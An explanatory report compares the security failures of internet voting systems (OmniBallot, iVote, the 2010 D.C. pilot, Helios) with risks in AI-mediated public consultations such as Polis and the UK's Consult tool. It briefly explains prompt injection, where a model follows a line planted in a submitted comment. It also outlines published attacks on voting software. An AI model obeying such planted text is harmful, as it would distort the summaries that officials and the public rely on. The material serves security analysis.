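# Online voting failures and the security of AI-mediated public participation

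## What must a vote and an AI-mediated consultation each protect?

Internet voting means casting a ballot over the internet from a device that the election authority does not control, usually the voter's own phone or laptop. Estonia and some Swiss cantons offer it in binding public votes. Most election security researchers think it is too insecure for such votes. In January 2026, 21 computer scientists signed Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, which argues that no known or foreseeable technology can fix the problem. In 2020, four US federal agencies gave state election officials restricted guidance on the risks of returning ballots electronically, which they made public for the 2024 elections as CISA's *Risk Management for Electronic Ballot Delivery, Marking, and Return*.

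Between elections, governments also ask people to comment on draft rules, sign petitions, join online deliberations and report problems, and software increasingly reads the answers. An AI-mediated platform is a service in which an AI system drafts, sorts, summarises or weighs what members of the public submit to an institution. Such platforms have had far less scrutiny than voting systems. Weinberg (2026) points out in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that electoral technology has international monitoring norms, while AI tools for public deliberation work in a "near-total standards vacuum". Yet both rely on phones, logins and servers, and both end in a count or a summary. Election researchers have spent decades finding out how these parts fail.

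### Some security vocabulary

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they want, what they could gain access to, and which parts the designers assume to be honest. Calling a system "secure" means little without one. A village-hall count is well protected against a dishonest clerk, because other people are watching, but poorly protected against a fire. The threat model for an online vote has to include criminals and hostile states anywhere in the world, as well as the staff who run the servers.

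Integrity means that nobody can alter, drop or invent input without somebody noticing. Secrecy means that nobody learns more about a person's input than they should, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Elections aim for an unusually strong form of secrecy called receipt-freeness, which means that voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to. This prevents them from showing a vote buyer that they voted as agreed.

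Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. The authority publishes one, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps the other, the only key that can unscramble it. Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2015) explain in *End-to-end verifiability*, a pamphlet for election officials, that the scrambling must include randomness so that two encryptions of the same vote look different. Otherwise an eavesdropper could encrypt "yes" with the published key and look for matches. Encryption protects a vote on its way to the authority, but not from a phone that changes the vote before encrypting it.

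A large language model is a program that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. People then steer it with written instructions. The same input can produce different output on different runs. Because the model receives its instructions and the material to be processed as one stream of text, it may follow a sentence in a comment as an instruction instead of summarising it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

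### The platforms

Opinion-mapping tools predate language models. The best known is Polis, open-source software that has been used for public consultations in Taiwan, Finland and the United Kingdom. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind the software, explains in *Polis* that participants write statements of under 140 characters and click agree, disagree or pass on statements by others. An algorithm then groups people who responded similarly and picks out the statements that all the groups support. Most conversations are small. Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 of them in *It Takes Three to Converse* and found a median of 332 participants, though the largest had more than 33,000.

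In an AI-mediated consultation, participants send in opinions and a language model drafts a consensus statement, a text that people with differing views can accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known example. The drafting instructions can contain rules that, in an election, would have gone through a legislature. The prompt in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tells a model to label every opinion as agree, disagree or unclear, compare the counts with a threshold, and write one "consensus view" that respects the majority's decision. If the "agree" count equals the threshold, the verdict is "disagree".

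Other systems sort replies to government consultations. Open comment periods let everyone speak, but Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) observe in *Position* that participants broadcast their views without engaging with one another, and that agencies struggle to find useful information in large volumes of near-identical text. The British government built a tool called Consult to sort the replies. *Consult*, a May 2025 public record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the steps. A language model (GPT-4o in that version) judges whether each reply supports or opposes the proposal. It drafts a list of topics from batches of replies, merges the duplicates and rewords the topics neutrally. Then it goes back through every reply and assigns topics to it. Civil servants can edit the output.

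The tool has since handled more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, plus 22 hours of expert checking, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. By July 2026 the tool had a waiting list, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) gave 2027 as the date for rollout to all departments. The Department for Transport has developed its own similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science.

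Public participation also includes channels for complaints and ratings. Someone might report a dangerous product to a regulator or give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down, and a model may decide which reports a human reads first. Oversight input means the complaints, incident reports, ratings and views on rules that the public or reviewers send to those who oversee an institution or an AI system.

### One vote and one comment

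A resident whose town is thinking of closing a road to cars might vote on the plan in an online referendum and also write two paragraphs for the council's consultation. Her vote and her comments pass through the same chain: person, device, identity check, transmission, storage, aggregation, published result, decision. At any link, somebody might alter, lose, expose, forge or buy her input.

Nobody can stand over a voter in a polling booth, but at home a husband or an employer can, and a vote buyer can watch her tap the screen. In his book chapter *Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology?*, Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, cites a mail-ballot fraud in North Carolina as a reminder that all voting outside the booth runs this risk, and warns that electronic voting may let fraudsters coordinate on a much larger scale. A buyer gets less for his money from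 her comment to a consultation, since it is one among thousands and the council can ignore it, and giving her a template to copy is ordinary campaigning.

Her phone is the endpoint, the device she uses to take part. Malware on it can show her one vote and send another, and the Princeton CITP statement lists this weakness first. Malware could rewrite her comment just as easily, but she would be more likely to notice, at least if the council publishes comments, because people recognise their own words. An attacker has little reason to infect thousands of phones to influence a road consultation. But an AI writing assistant that she installed herself might change her meaning without an attacker.

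Voting and consultation differ most in how they check identity. An election authority has a list of who may vote and can refuse a second ballot. Organisers of consultations want to make taking part easy, and often check very little. Baseline Polis recognises a returning participant by a cookie, a small file in the browser, so a person who clears it may count as several people, as Gelauff notes. This allows a Sybil attack, in which one actor takes part under many false or borrowed identities. Petitions fall in between, because signatures have legal force but are easier to fake than ballots. In Benaloh, Rønne and Volkamer's *Trustworthy Evidence-Based Elections*, the report of an October 2025 research seminar, Reto König of Bern University of Applied Sciences describes how fraud in collecting signatures pushed Switzerland towards doing so electronically, with strict requirements to protect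 signers' privacy.

Votes and consultation responses are both best protected during transmission, when ordinary web encryption hides their content and exposes tampering. The remaining risk at this stage is that an attacker floods the server with junk traffic on the last evening. A voter who misses the deadline as a result loses her vote, but a council can keep its consultation open for another week.

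An intruder or a dishonest employee could change votes stored on the server. To guard against this, election cryptographers propose that the authority publish every encrypted vote, so that each voter can look for her own. This is one part of end-to-end verifiability, which means that voters can check that the system recorded their votes as they intended, and anyone can check that the count includes the recorded votes. Most deliberation platforms have no equivalent. Ford writes that nearly all of them depend on one central server, and that anyone who broke into it could corrupt the whole process undetected.

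Legitimate moderation also removes input on the server. Organisers of 112 Polis conversations rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted, though large conversations dominate this pooled figure and the typical conversation rejected a far smaller share. Many of the rejected statements were presumably duplicates or off topic. But Polis doesn't notify participants whether their statements were accepted, so they cannot tell routine moderation from censorship. The grouping algorithm also ignores votes on statements that organisers later reject. Gelauff found roughly 161,000 such votes, not counting participants' votes on their own statements.

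Counting votes is addition, so anyone with the list can redo it. Some systems can also add up votes while they are still encrypted and then prove the total correct, as Benaloh and colleagues describe. But a person or a model has to read each comment and decide what it means. DSIT tested this step by giving two policy advisers and the model 200 replies to each of three questions, with a senior adviser's answers as the reference. The model matched the senior adviser about 85% of the time on whether a reply was for or against the proposal, roughly as well as the human labellers did. The advisers also made 29 procedural errors in 1,200 responses, such as skipping a reply or putting a label in the wrong place, so human review can lose comments too.

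An election authority publishes vote totals, whereas a consultation team publishes a report that may be impossible to trace back to a participant's submission. Polis has this problem even though organisers can export its votes. The software builds each grouping of participants on the previous one, but the export contains only the final state, so Gelauff could not reproduce the published groups. Grouping the final votes afresh gave the same number of groups as published in 70 of 112 conversations. Such mismatches can occur without tampering, so a mismatch alone does not show that anyone altered the result.

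The last thing to protect is the decision. Most work on election security stops at the published result, because in an election the result settles the matter. *Beyond voting* (Ford, 2025), a talk at the same October seminar, proposed moving from end-to-end (E2E) voting to "E2E democracy". It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's list of what democracy requires, which includes control of the agenda and an informed understanding of the issues as well as equal votes. Even a perfectly verified count doesn't show who chose the question or what voters knew when they answered it. Ford would add citizens' assemblies drawn by lot and "liquid" democracy, in which people lend their vote to someone they trust on a given topic. The proposal would rest on proof of personhood, a way to show that each account belongs to one real human being, with protection against coercion.

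The proposal has the right scope, which includes the subject of this report. It is less convincing as an extension of voting researchers' methods, because cryptographers can prove that a total matches a list of encrypted ballots, but nobody has a comparable proof that an agenda was fair. Advocates of online deliberation also disagree on the remedy. Enríquez and colleagues argue against restructuring representation through delegated votes. They would rather have language models help people deliberate, while keeping the models separate from formal decisions.

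### Four differences

A ballot offers a short list of choices, so software can reject anything else. Software can't check free text this way, so the resident's two paragraphs could include her address, a view that fits none of the topics, or a line addressed to the model that will read them. Polis combines both formats, because participants write statements freely but respond to them with three fixed choices. Anyone with the exported votes can recount them.

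Consultations are also often easier to verify than votes because they don't always need secrecy. Benaloh and colleagues point out that an election would be easy to verify if the authority posted every voter's name beside their vote. Elections need difficult cryptography because this would destroy the secret ballot. A council can often post comments under their authors' names, so anyone who commented can check whether theirs is missing. But publication itself exposes people with something to fear, such as an employee complaining about an employer.

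An election result is also binding, while a consultation is normally advisory. That lowers the reward for cheating, but it also removes much of the means of putting things right, since there is no losing candidate to demand a recount. DSIT states that Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, leaving complaints to each department's usual procedure. This is reasonable as long as officials treat the output as preliminary. The UK government also credited the tool with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, although the team also reviewed stakeholders' responses by hand. When hurried officials rely on an advisory summary, it has some of a vote's influence over the outcome but lacks its safeguards.

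The most important difference seems to be that an election has one correct tally, while a consultation has many defensible summaries. One study would not be enough to support this claim, but several point the same way. In the DSIT test, two human labellers chose the same themes for a reply only 62% of the time. In the water review, two expert groups agreed with each other 55% of the time, while Consult agreed with at least one of them 83% of the time. The 83% figure favours Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. F1 scores, which combine how many of the right themes a reader found with how few wrong ones it added, give a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

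When there is no right answer to check a summary against, evaluators have asked people to judge it. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people each gave an opinion on a public question, then rated a summary on how well it represented them, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they approved of it as a basis for policy.

This looseness makes cheating harder to detect. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and a summary that folds those 200 into "community impact". An honest analyst might do this to save space, and a dishonest one to bury the complaint. A recount exposes a wrong vote total, but here an auditor would have to get people to re-sort a random sample of the comments and check whether their disagreements with the model lean in one direction.

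## How have online voting systems been broken?

A recount can correct a wrong total only if the stored ballots still match what the voters chose. In an internet election an attacker can break that match on the voter's device, on the server that receives the ballots, or on the computers in the election office. The 21 signatories of the Princeton CITP statement name the same three places. Researchers have built working attacks on the voter's device and the server, and have described but not tried an attack on the election office's computers.

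### The voter's device

OmniBallot, a website made by the company Democracy Live, delivers ballots to absentee voters in parts of the United States. A few states and counties also let voters return their marked ballots through it. Delaware did so in its 2020 presidential primary for anyone who was ill, quarantining or social distancing because of Covid-19, which covered practically the whole state. Specter and Halderman analyzed the Delaware version in *Security Analysis of the Democracy Live Online Voting System*. Probing a live election server would have raised legal and ethical problems, so they downloaded the part of the software that runs in the voter's browser, worked out what it did, and ran it against a stand-in server they built.

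When nobody tampers with a vote, the voter's browser sends two messages to Democracy Live. The first contains the choices she made after logging in. The company's server turns them into a PDF ballot and returns a link to the file with an ID number. The browser shows her the PDF. If she approves it, she presses submit, and the browser sends a second message containing the ID number but not her choices, as the signal to pass that ballot on to officials.

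Now suppose she has a malicious browser extension. She chooses Adams, but the extension changes her choice to Baker before the first message leaves her computer, and the server produces a ballot for Baker. When the PDF comes back, the extension edits the copy on her screen to show Adams. She checks the preview, sees Adams and presses submit. The ID number of the Baker ballot goes to Democracy Live, and the officials print and count a vote for Baker. Democracy Live has received the usual two messages in the usual order from a voter who proved her identity, so neither the company nor the officials can reliably detect the change.

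This attack needs only control of the browser, which many criminals already have, and doesn't depend on a bug in OmniBallot. Specter and Halderman mention a network of more than nine million infected PCs that Microsoft had taken down that year, and more than 500 malicious Chrome extensions with millions of users in total. Criminals sometimes rent out networks of infected PCs. The harmful code could also come through the companies that supplied the voting page's software, because the page loaded some of it from Google and Cloudflare, and Amazon hosted the rest.

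Five years earlier, researchers had built a working attack of this second kind in Australia. The state of New South Wales took about 280,000 votes, 5% of the total, through a system called iVote in its March 2015 election. Officials had assured the public that a vote was "fully encrypted and safeguarded, it can't be tampered with". Halderman and Teague (2015), in *The New South Wales iVote System*, tested the publicly accessible parts while voting was under way. The main server was well configured, but the voting page also loaded a visitor-statistics script from an outside company whose server scored an F on a standard security test.

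That server still accepted weak 512-bit encryption keys, a holdover from American export rules of the 1990s. Breaking one took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. An attacker who had done so, and who controlled the voter's wifi or a router along the way, could impersonate the statistics server and supply a malicious script, which the browser would run inside the voting page. Halderman and Teague's script replaced the vote with a different one before the page encrypted it. The script also sent the voter's real choice and login details to a machine the researchers controlled.

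Halderman and Teague tried this only on their own mock votes, on a public practice site that used substantially the same code. They reported the flaw on a Friday afternoon, and the electoral commission removed the script around midday on Saturday. By then voting had been open for five days and about 66,000 people had used the vulnerable system. The last seat in the upper house was decided by 3,177 votes. Because each switched vote narrows the gap by two, changing about 1,600 of those ballots, or roughly one in forty, might have been enough to change the result. Halderman and Teague found no evidence that anyone had done this, but the election records were not enough to rule it out. iVote let voters check their recorded vote by telephone, but the researchers found several ways around this check.

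Any election authority would have struggled with the timing. Researchers had published the key-breaking attack on 3 March, less than two weeks before voting began, and many voters probably had not yet updated their browsers. A second, stronger attack affected all the popular browsers. One of the two researchers had helped to discover it but could not mention it publicly because the browser makers were still fixing the flaw. Removing the statistics script happened to block both attacks. A less scrupulous person with the same knowledge could have used the second attack until the polls closed.

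### The server

Breaking into the server can give an attacker every vote, not just those cast on infected devices. Washington, D.C., planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website in November 2010. Days before real voters were due to use it, the city's election board ran a mock election and invited anyone to attack the system. In *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*, Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012) describe how their team of four from the University of Michigan attacked it.

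Each voter received an ID number and a 16-character PIN by post, logged in, downloaded a ballot as a PDF, marked it and uploaded it. The server encrypted every ballot with a public key, and officials kept the private key offline. After the election, they were to move the files to a computer without a network connection, decrypt and print them, and count them with the postal ballots. In theory, an attacker who broke into the server would find only encrypted ballots.

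To encrypt a ballot, however, the server ran a command that included the uploaded file's name, and it kept whatever file extension the voter had supplied. The program that ran these commands also executed any text inside certain brackets, so an attacker could upload a file with a command in its extension and the server would run it. Prompt injection exploits the same mistake of treating a participant's input as a command. In this case, a programmer could have prevented the attack by typing single quotation marks instead of double ones. The Michigan team found the error after a few hours with the published source code.

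Within 48 hours of the launch, the team had almost complete control of the server. They used the public key to encrypt forged ballots and replaced every ballot on the server with them. Then they altered the program to replace each new ballot too and save the original where they could collect it. The server had also left unencrypted copies of the ballots cast before the break-in in a temporary folder, and the team used its logs to match nearly all of them to voters. The same folder held a 937-page file of the letters to the real registered voters, with the PINs for the real election, and the city would not have had time to mail replacement letters.

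Officials did not notice the intrusion for nearly two business days, although the team had deliberately left a clue by making the thank-you page play the University of Michigan's fight song after each vote. Officials shut down the servers about 36 hours after the attack ended, apparently alerted by a mailing-list email asking what tune successful voters were hearing. Their intrusion detector missed the attack because it could not read the encrypted web traffic that carried it. Meanwhile, the intruders were watching the server room through two webcams that had no password. The city dropped online ballot return for the November election.

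The careless mistakes in this 2010 pilot somewhat limit what it shows about other systems, since a better team would have avoided the quotation-mark error. The attackers also had the source code, but Wolchok and colleagues note that a determined attacker can buy or steal it. The failure to detect the attack would worry builders of far better systems, because a quiet attacker would not have played the music that gave this one away. Even if the test had found no problems, it would have been weak evidence of security, because the city announced the start date only three days ahead and the server's logs showed only a handful of feeble attempts by other testers.

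Server controls can also miss attacks. Democracy Live kept OmniBallot votes in an Amazon storage service that can stop anyone from altering a file once it is saved. Specter and Halderman point out that this doesn't prevent changes before the file is saved, so malicious code on the company's server could show the voter one PDF and store another. After a small pilot in Washington State in January 2020, the company ran what it described as a security audit, which consisted of ten searches of its server logs. The searches apparently did not look for changes to the voting software. An audit by the company's own staff is also little help if one of them is the attacker.

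### The election office

In some systems, including D.C.'s and OmniBallot, officials print the electronic ballots and count them with the postal votes. An attacker could therefore also change ballots on the computer that opens and prints the files. Wolchok and colleagues considered attacking D.C.'s offline computer by uploading a malicious ballot, since PDF readers have a long history of security flaws. Keeping the computer offline might even have helped them, because it would have delayed security updates. They didn't need this attack and didn't try it. The Princeton CITP signatories add that county election computers are no better protected than the government and business servers that intruders regularly break into.

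The printouts can give a false sense of security. Paper ballots make an election safer because officials can recount them by hand. But voters never see these printouts, so a hand count would only repeat whatever the computer printed.

This is why Specter and Halderman rate three uses of OmniBallot so differently. They call the risk moderate when voters print a blank ballot, mark it by hand and mail it; high when voters mark it on the website before printing; and severe when they return it online. Research on ballot-marking machines has found that the vast majority of voters miss errors on the printed sheet, which adds to the risk of marking on screen. After the analysis, Delaware and New Jersey stopped using OmniBallot for online return, but Delaware continued to accept ballots through a webmail service with broadly similar risks.

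### An outage that voided three elections

iVote's career ended without any attacker. For the local elections of December 2021, New South Wales extended it to anyone who would be outside their council area on polling day. Voting is compulsory there and the pandemic was still on. More than 670,000 people's ballots came in through iVote, against 234,401 at the 2019 state election and over 100,000 more than the commission had planned and tested for, according to Miragliotta and Murray (2022), in *iVote, the 2021 NSW Government Elections and the Future of Internet Voting*. The server faltered twice on polling day, and some voters never received the security credential that they needed to log in.

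The commission then modelled what the missing votes might have done in each of 122 council elections. The numbers were tiny:

| Election | Estimated missing votes | Chance of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Kempsey | 34 | 61% |
| Singleton | 55 | 43% |
| Shellharbour Ward A | 54 | 7% |

The commission asked the state's Supreme Court to rule on the three elections, and in March 2022 the judge found that the failure could have changed who won at least one seat in each. Under proportional representation, votes pass between candidates in sequence, so he could not safely cancel one seat and keep the rest, and he voided all three elections. The case involved 22 councillors whom nobody accused of wrongdoing, and some complained of damage to their reputations and finances.

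The commission had some warning. A review it had commissioned found a risk of malfunction because the platform had received no major investment since 2019, and the commissioner had complained of piecemeal funding. The commission suspended iVote for the 2023 state election. The charity Vision Australia objected that blind people would again have to tell someone else how they wanted to vote. InnovationAus' *Budget crunch sinks NSW digital voting revival* reported that a replacement for blind and low-vision voters was due by 2027, until the state government turned down three funding proposals. The state MP Nathan Hagarty told parliament that the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Elections) Bill 2026* would enable "technology-assisted voting" for the same group. The term does not necessarily mean internet voting, since the NSW Electoral Commission's *Technology assisted voting* (2023) also uses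 it for telephone and kiosk voting.

### One attacker, many ballots

Paper elections also suffer fraud, but critics of internet voting argue that one person can alter far more votes online. To change a million paper ballots, someone has to get hold of them and alter them one at a time. Park, Specter and colleagues, in *Going from bad to worse*, contrast this with a remote programmer, who could in principle alter millions of electronic ballots in milliseconds by changing a line of code. The Princeton CITP signatories say that people who attempt large-scale absentee ballot fraud are typically caught and convicted. An online attacker may be in another country, beyond the reach of the police.

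Park and colleagues connect this to software independence, which means that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. OmniBallot's online return lacks this property, while hand-marked paper has it because people can count the ballots without trusting any program.

A small number of votes can decide a close contest, as the New South Wales figures show, so an attacker may not need many online votes to change the result. The attacker doesn't need particular victims either, since anyone in the state with a badly protected computer will do. This argument seems strongest for servers and shared code, where one break-in reaches everybody. With phones and laptops, the attacker has to infect a large number first, or pay someone who already has. It is still reasonable to argue that low online turnout in most places limits what an attacker can steal. Halderman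 and Teague partly accept this, and if trials must go ahead, they would restrict them to people who have no safer way to vote.

### "We bank online"

Fraud is easier to remedy in online banking than in online voting. Banks lose money to online fraud but treat it as a cost of doing business, and merchants and insurers absorb some of it. A customer can read her statement, spot a payment she didn't make and often get the bank to reverse it. Wolchok and colleagues argue that an election authority cannot keep records of that kind without giving up the secret ballot, because they would show how each person voted. Park and colleagues mention cryptocurrency as an intermediate case. It has few such protections, and its users have lost hundreds of millions of dollars to theft, fraud and mistakes, often with nobody to compensate them.

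Park and colleagues also say that there is no way to undo the harm to voters after a compromised election. New South Wales is a partial counterexample, because a court there ordered fresh elections. That remedy was slow and expensive, and turnout tends to fall at elections held off schedule. More importantly, it was available only because the commission knew that voters had been locked out and could estimate how many. If votes were changed secretly, nobody would know that a new election was needed.

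Their other reply is that elections attract hostile states, which don't care about money and want to change a result or ruin confidence in it. This seems the weaker of the two replies, because banks also face capable attackers. The secrecy problem would remain even if the attackers were amateurs, but it doesn't apply to every kind of participation, since someone who signs a public comment can check it much as she would check a payment.

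### What official bodies concluded

In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, said that marked ballots should not be sent over the internet at present because "no known technology guarantees the secrecy, security, and verifiability" of such a ballot. The passage appears in *Consensus Studies Examining Internet Voting* (2024), a collection by Verified Voting, a nonprofit that favours paper ballots. In the 2020 CISA guidance, four federal agencies rated electronic ballot return as high-risk even with safeguards, warned that large-scale attacks were possible, and recommended paper.

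In 2022, a working group at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that it was not feasible to write standards for secure and private online ballot return. The finding carries extra weight because the group's funder, Tusk Philanthropies, campaigns for every American to be able to vote by phone.

The National Academies did not rule out future systems with very robust guarantees. The 21 signatories of the January 2026 statement expect none, although they support continued research. The statement and the studies come partly from the same researchers. J. Alex Halderman, who worked on the D.C., iVote and OmniBallot studies, signed the statement, as did Teague and Specter. Still, the findings cover different vendors and countries. Princeton CITP's *Democracy Live internet voting* lists systems that researchers found insecure in Washington, Estonia, Australia, Switzerland and West Virginia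 between 2010 and 2020.

Supporters of online voting can fairly say that none of the three studies caught a real attacker changing real votes. Many American officials accept the risk for people who would otherwise struggle to vote. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Balancing Security, Access, and Privacy in Electronic Ballot Transmission*, at least 31 states use electronic ballot return to some extent, mostly for military and overseas voters. Some supporters now base their case on software that lets voters check their own ballots, such as VoteSecure, which the Mobile Voting Foundation released in November 2025.

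## Why is a secret online vote so hard to check?

The designers of systems like VoteSecure assume that an attacker may already control some of the software, so they try to make sure somebody would notice a changed result rather than rely on keeping every attacker out.

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US standards agency NIST called this goal software independence in a draft for the committee that writes American voting-machine guidelines (Rivest and Wack, 2006). Hand-marked paper ballots have this property, but OmniBallot's online return does not. In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) suggests a thought experiment to test for it. A system fails if someone who secretly replaced all the voting software with their own could change the winner without fear of discovery.

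Software independence requires that somebody be able to notice a fault and report it, but Rivest accepts that some faults leave "no tangible proof". He also assumes that enough voters are paying attention. If officials can detect a wrong result but must rerun the election to correct it, he calls the system only weakly software-independent.

Online systems try to reach software independence through three checks, which together make up end-to-end verifiability. Kiniry and Zimmerman, in *An open engine for checking ballots*, describe them for VoteSecure, which they built at the company Free & Fair. "Cast as intended" means that the encrypted ballot contains the voter's real choices. "Recorded as cast" means that the same encrypted ballot appears in the election's public record. "Counted as recorded" means that nobody added, removed or changed a ballot between that record and the count. Cortier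 and Lallemand (2018), in *Voting*, list a further requirement that only legitimate voters have voted. Without it, a dishonest authority could add ballots for people who did not vote, and real voters' own checks would still succeed.

### A three-vote election

Helios is an open-source voting website that lets anyone check the count. According to *Exploiting re-voting in the Helios election system* (2016), Princeton University and the Catholic University of Louvain have used it. Helios can add up votes while they are still encrypted, and the same method works with numbers small enough to check by hand.

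Ann, Ben and Carla are voting on whether to close their road to cars. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 36 becomes 13. The authority publishes the numbers 2 and 6 and keeps 9 as its secret key. The 6 comes from the other two numbers, since 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 6.

To encrypt a vote, each phone picks a secret random number *r* and publishes two numbers. The first is 2ʳ, and the second is 6ʳ for a no or twice that for a yes. 6ʳ is a mask that hides the vote. Anyone with the secret key, 9, can work out the mask from the first number, because (2ʳ)⁹ equals (2⁹)ʳ, which is 6ʳ.

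| Voter | Vote | Secret random number | First published number | Second published number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Ben | no | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Carla | yes | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Anyone can multiply the first numbers together (8 × 4 × 9 leaves 12) and the second numbers together (18 × 13 × 4 leaves 16). Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the pair 12 and 16 encrypts the total. The authority raises 12 to the power of 9, which leaves 4, the combined mask. Dividing 16 by 4 gives 4, or 2², so the authority learns that two people voted yes without decrypting anyone's ballot.

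Real systems use far larger numbers, because with 23 anybody could find the key by trying each power in turn. They also need zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The authority uses one to prove that 4 is the right mask without revealing its key. Each phone uses one to prove that its ballot contains a 0 or a 1, since otherwise Carla could encrypt a 50. VoteSecure instead has several officials shuffle the encrypted ballots, prove that they did so correctly, and only then decrypt them.

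Ann can now find her 8 and 18 on the public list, and anyone can redo the multiplication. But she still has to trust that her phone encrypted a yes when it produced 8 and 18.

### The lost key

One person who held the key 9 could decrypt Ann's ballot as easily as the total, so election designers split the key among several trustees. For example, three trustees could hold 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 9. Each raises 12 to the power of their share, which leaves 6, 3 and 13. Multiplying these gives the mask, 4, without anyone assembling the whole key. If the third trustee's share is missing, the other two cannot compute the mask.

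The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for the people who invent such systems, could not count the votes in its 2025 board election, which it ran on Helios. Decryption required a key share from each of three trustees, so that no two of them could collude to read individual votes. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his share. Voting had run from 17 October to 16 November, and the IACR held a second vote from 21 November to 20 December because of "the impossibility of computing the outcome" of the first (IACR, 2025).

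For the rerun, the association decided that any two of the three shares would be enough, and Michel Abdalla replaced Yung as a trustee, Graham Turner reported for the news site Digit. The new rule makes a lost key much less dangerous, but it also lets two colluding trustees read people's votes. The association could ask its members to vote again, but a national election authority would find that much harder and would have to explain that there had been no attack.

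### Opening a ballot to test the phone

A test often called the Benaloh challenge, after its inventor, Josh Benaloh, can show whether Ann's phone encrypted the right vote. The phone first displays the encrypted ballot, 8 and 18, and only afterward does Ann decide whether to cast it or open it. If she opens it, the phone has to reveal the random number, 3. On her laptop she calculates 2³, which is 8, and 6³ × 2, which leaves 18. The numbers match, so the phone encrypted a yes. If it had encrypted a no, the second number would have been 9, and no random number would make 8 and 9 an encryption of yes.

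Ann then has to throw the opened ballot away. The phone encrypts her vote again with a new random number, and she can open that ballot too or cast it unopened. Like striking a match from a box, opening a ballot tells her something about the others but uses that one up. The test works because the phone's software has to produce the numbers before Ann decides whether to open the ballot. Malware that cheats on every ballot will fail the test whenever somebody opens one.

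If Ann could open a ballot and then cast it, she could sell proof of how she voted. She could give a vote buyer the number 3, and he could do the same sum as her laptop and find 8 and 18 on the public list. Any calculation that convinces Ann would also convince him. He could write a program to do the sums and pay thousands of voters automatically.

Helios doesn't fully solve this problem because it encrypts the vote on the voter's own computer, so a voter who wants to sell her vote can save the random number. Lecture slides from NTUA (2025), the technical university in Athens, therefore describe Helios as suited to "low coercion environments". A cryptographers' board election is one example, since few people would pay for votes in it.

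### Receipts, coercers and fake credentials

Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced receipt-freeness, which would stop voters from selling proof of their votes. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson later found that this was not enough to prevent coercion. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) summarises three attacks that can work without a receipt. A coercer can make a voter submit an invalid ballot, forbid her to vote and check the public list of who did, or force her to hand over her login and then vote in her place.

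Juels and his colleagues therefore proposed coercion resistance, which means that a voter can disobey a coercer without the coercer being able to tell. Even a voter who wants to obey because she is being paid must have no way to prove that she did.

One method is re-voting, which Estonia uses. A voter whose husband watched her vote can vote again later, and only the last vote counts. But he can make her vote just before the deadline, or keep her ID card until the polls close.

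Juels and his colleagues suggested giving voters fake credentials. A credential is the secret code that lets a person cast a ballot. A fake one looks the same and seems to work, but the count silently leaves out any vote cast with it. A voter can give the fake one to her husband or sell it, and vote with the real one when she is alone. The difficulty moves to the moment she receives the credentials, when she must know which is real and be sure the authority hasn't kept the real one for itself, without being able to prove any of this to anyone else.

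*TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) describes the finished system, which Ford helped design. It uses a private booth at a registration office. The booth contains a kiosk with a printer and a stack of envelopes, each with its own random code. To get her real credential, the voter scans a ticket that an official gave her, and the kiosk prints a symbol and a first code. She picks any envelope with the same symbol and scans it. The kiosk then prints two more codes to finish the receipt, and she puts the receipt in the envelope. To make a fake credential, she scans an envelope first, and the kiosk prints everything at once. She marks each envelope with a pen in a way that only she understands.

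The order of these steps proves to the voter which credential is real. The kiosk's first code is a commitment, the envelope supplies a random question, and the last code contains the answer. Once the kiosk has printed its commitment, it can answer a random question correctly only if the credential is real. If it receives the question first, it can work backwards and print a commitment that fits, even for a fake credential. Both finished slips pass the same mathematical test, and neither shows the order of printing. The voter knows which credential is real because she watched, but a buyer who holds both envelopes can't tell.

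After the election, officials shuffle the ballots, remove the fakes, and publish proofs that they did so correctly. Voters can use the same credential for several elections, so they need to visit the office only once every few years. Even on slow hardware, the printing and computing take less than 20 seconds in total.

The design requires voters under pressure to trust the registration office not to help the coercer, although other voters don't need to trust it. The proof also fails if people can film themselves in the booth. The booth doesn't protect a vote from malware on the phone that later casts it, so a voter still needs something like the Benaloh challenge.

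Merino, Azhir and colleagues tested the process with 150 people in a suburban park in Boston (*E-Vote Your Conscience*, 2024). A quarter said that they or somebody they knew had experienced voter coercion or vote buying, most often by a family member. Of the 120 people who learned about fake credentials, 96% understood what they were for. About 87% of all participants created and activated their credentials without help.

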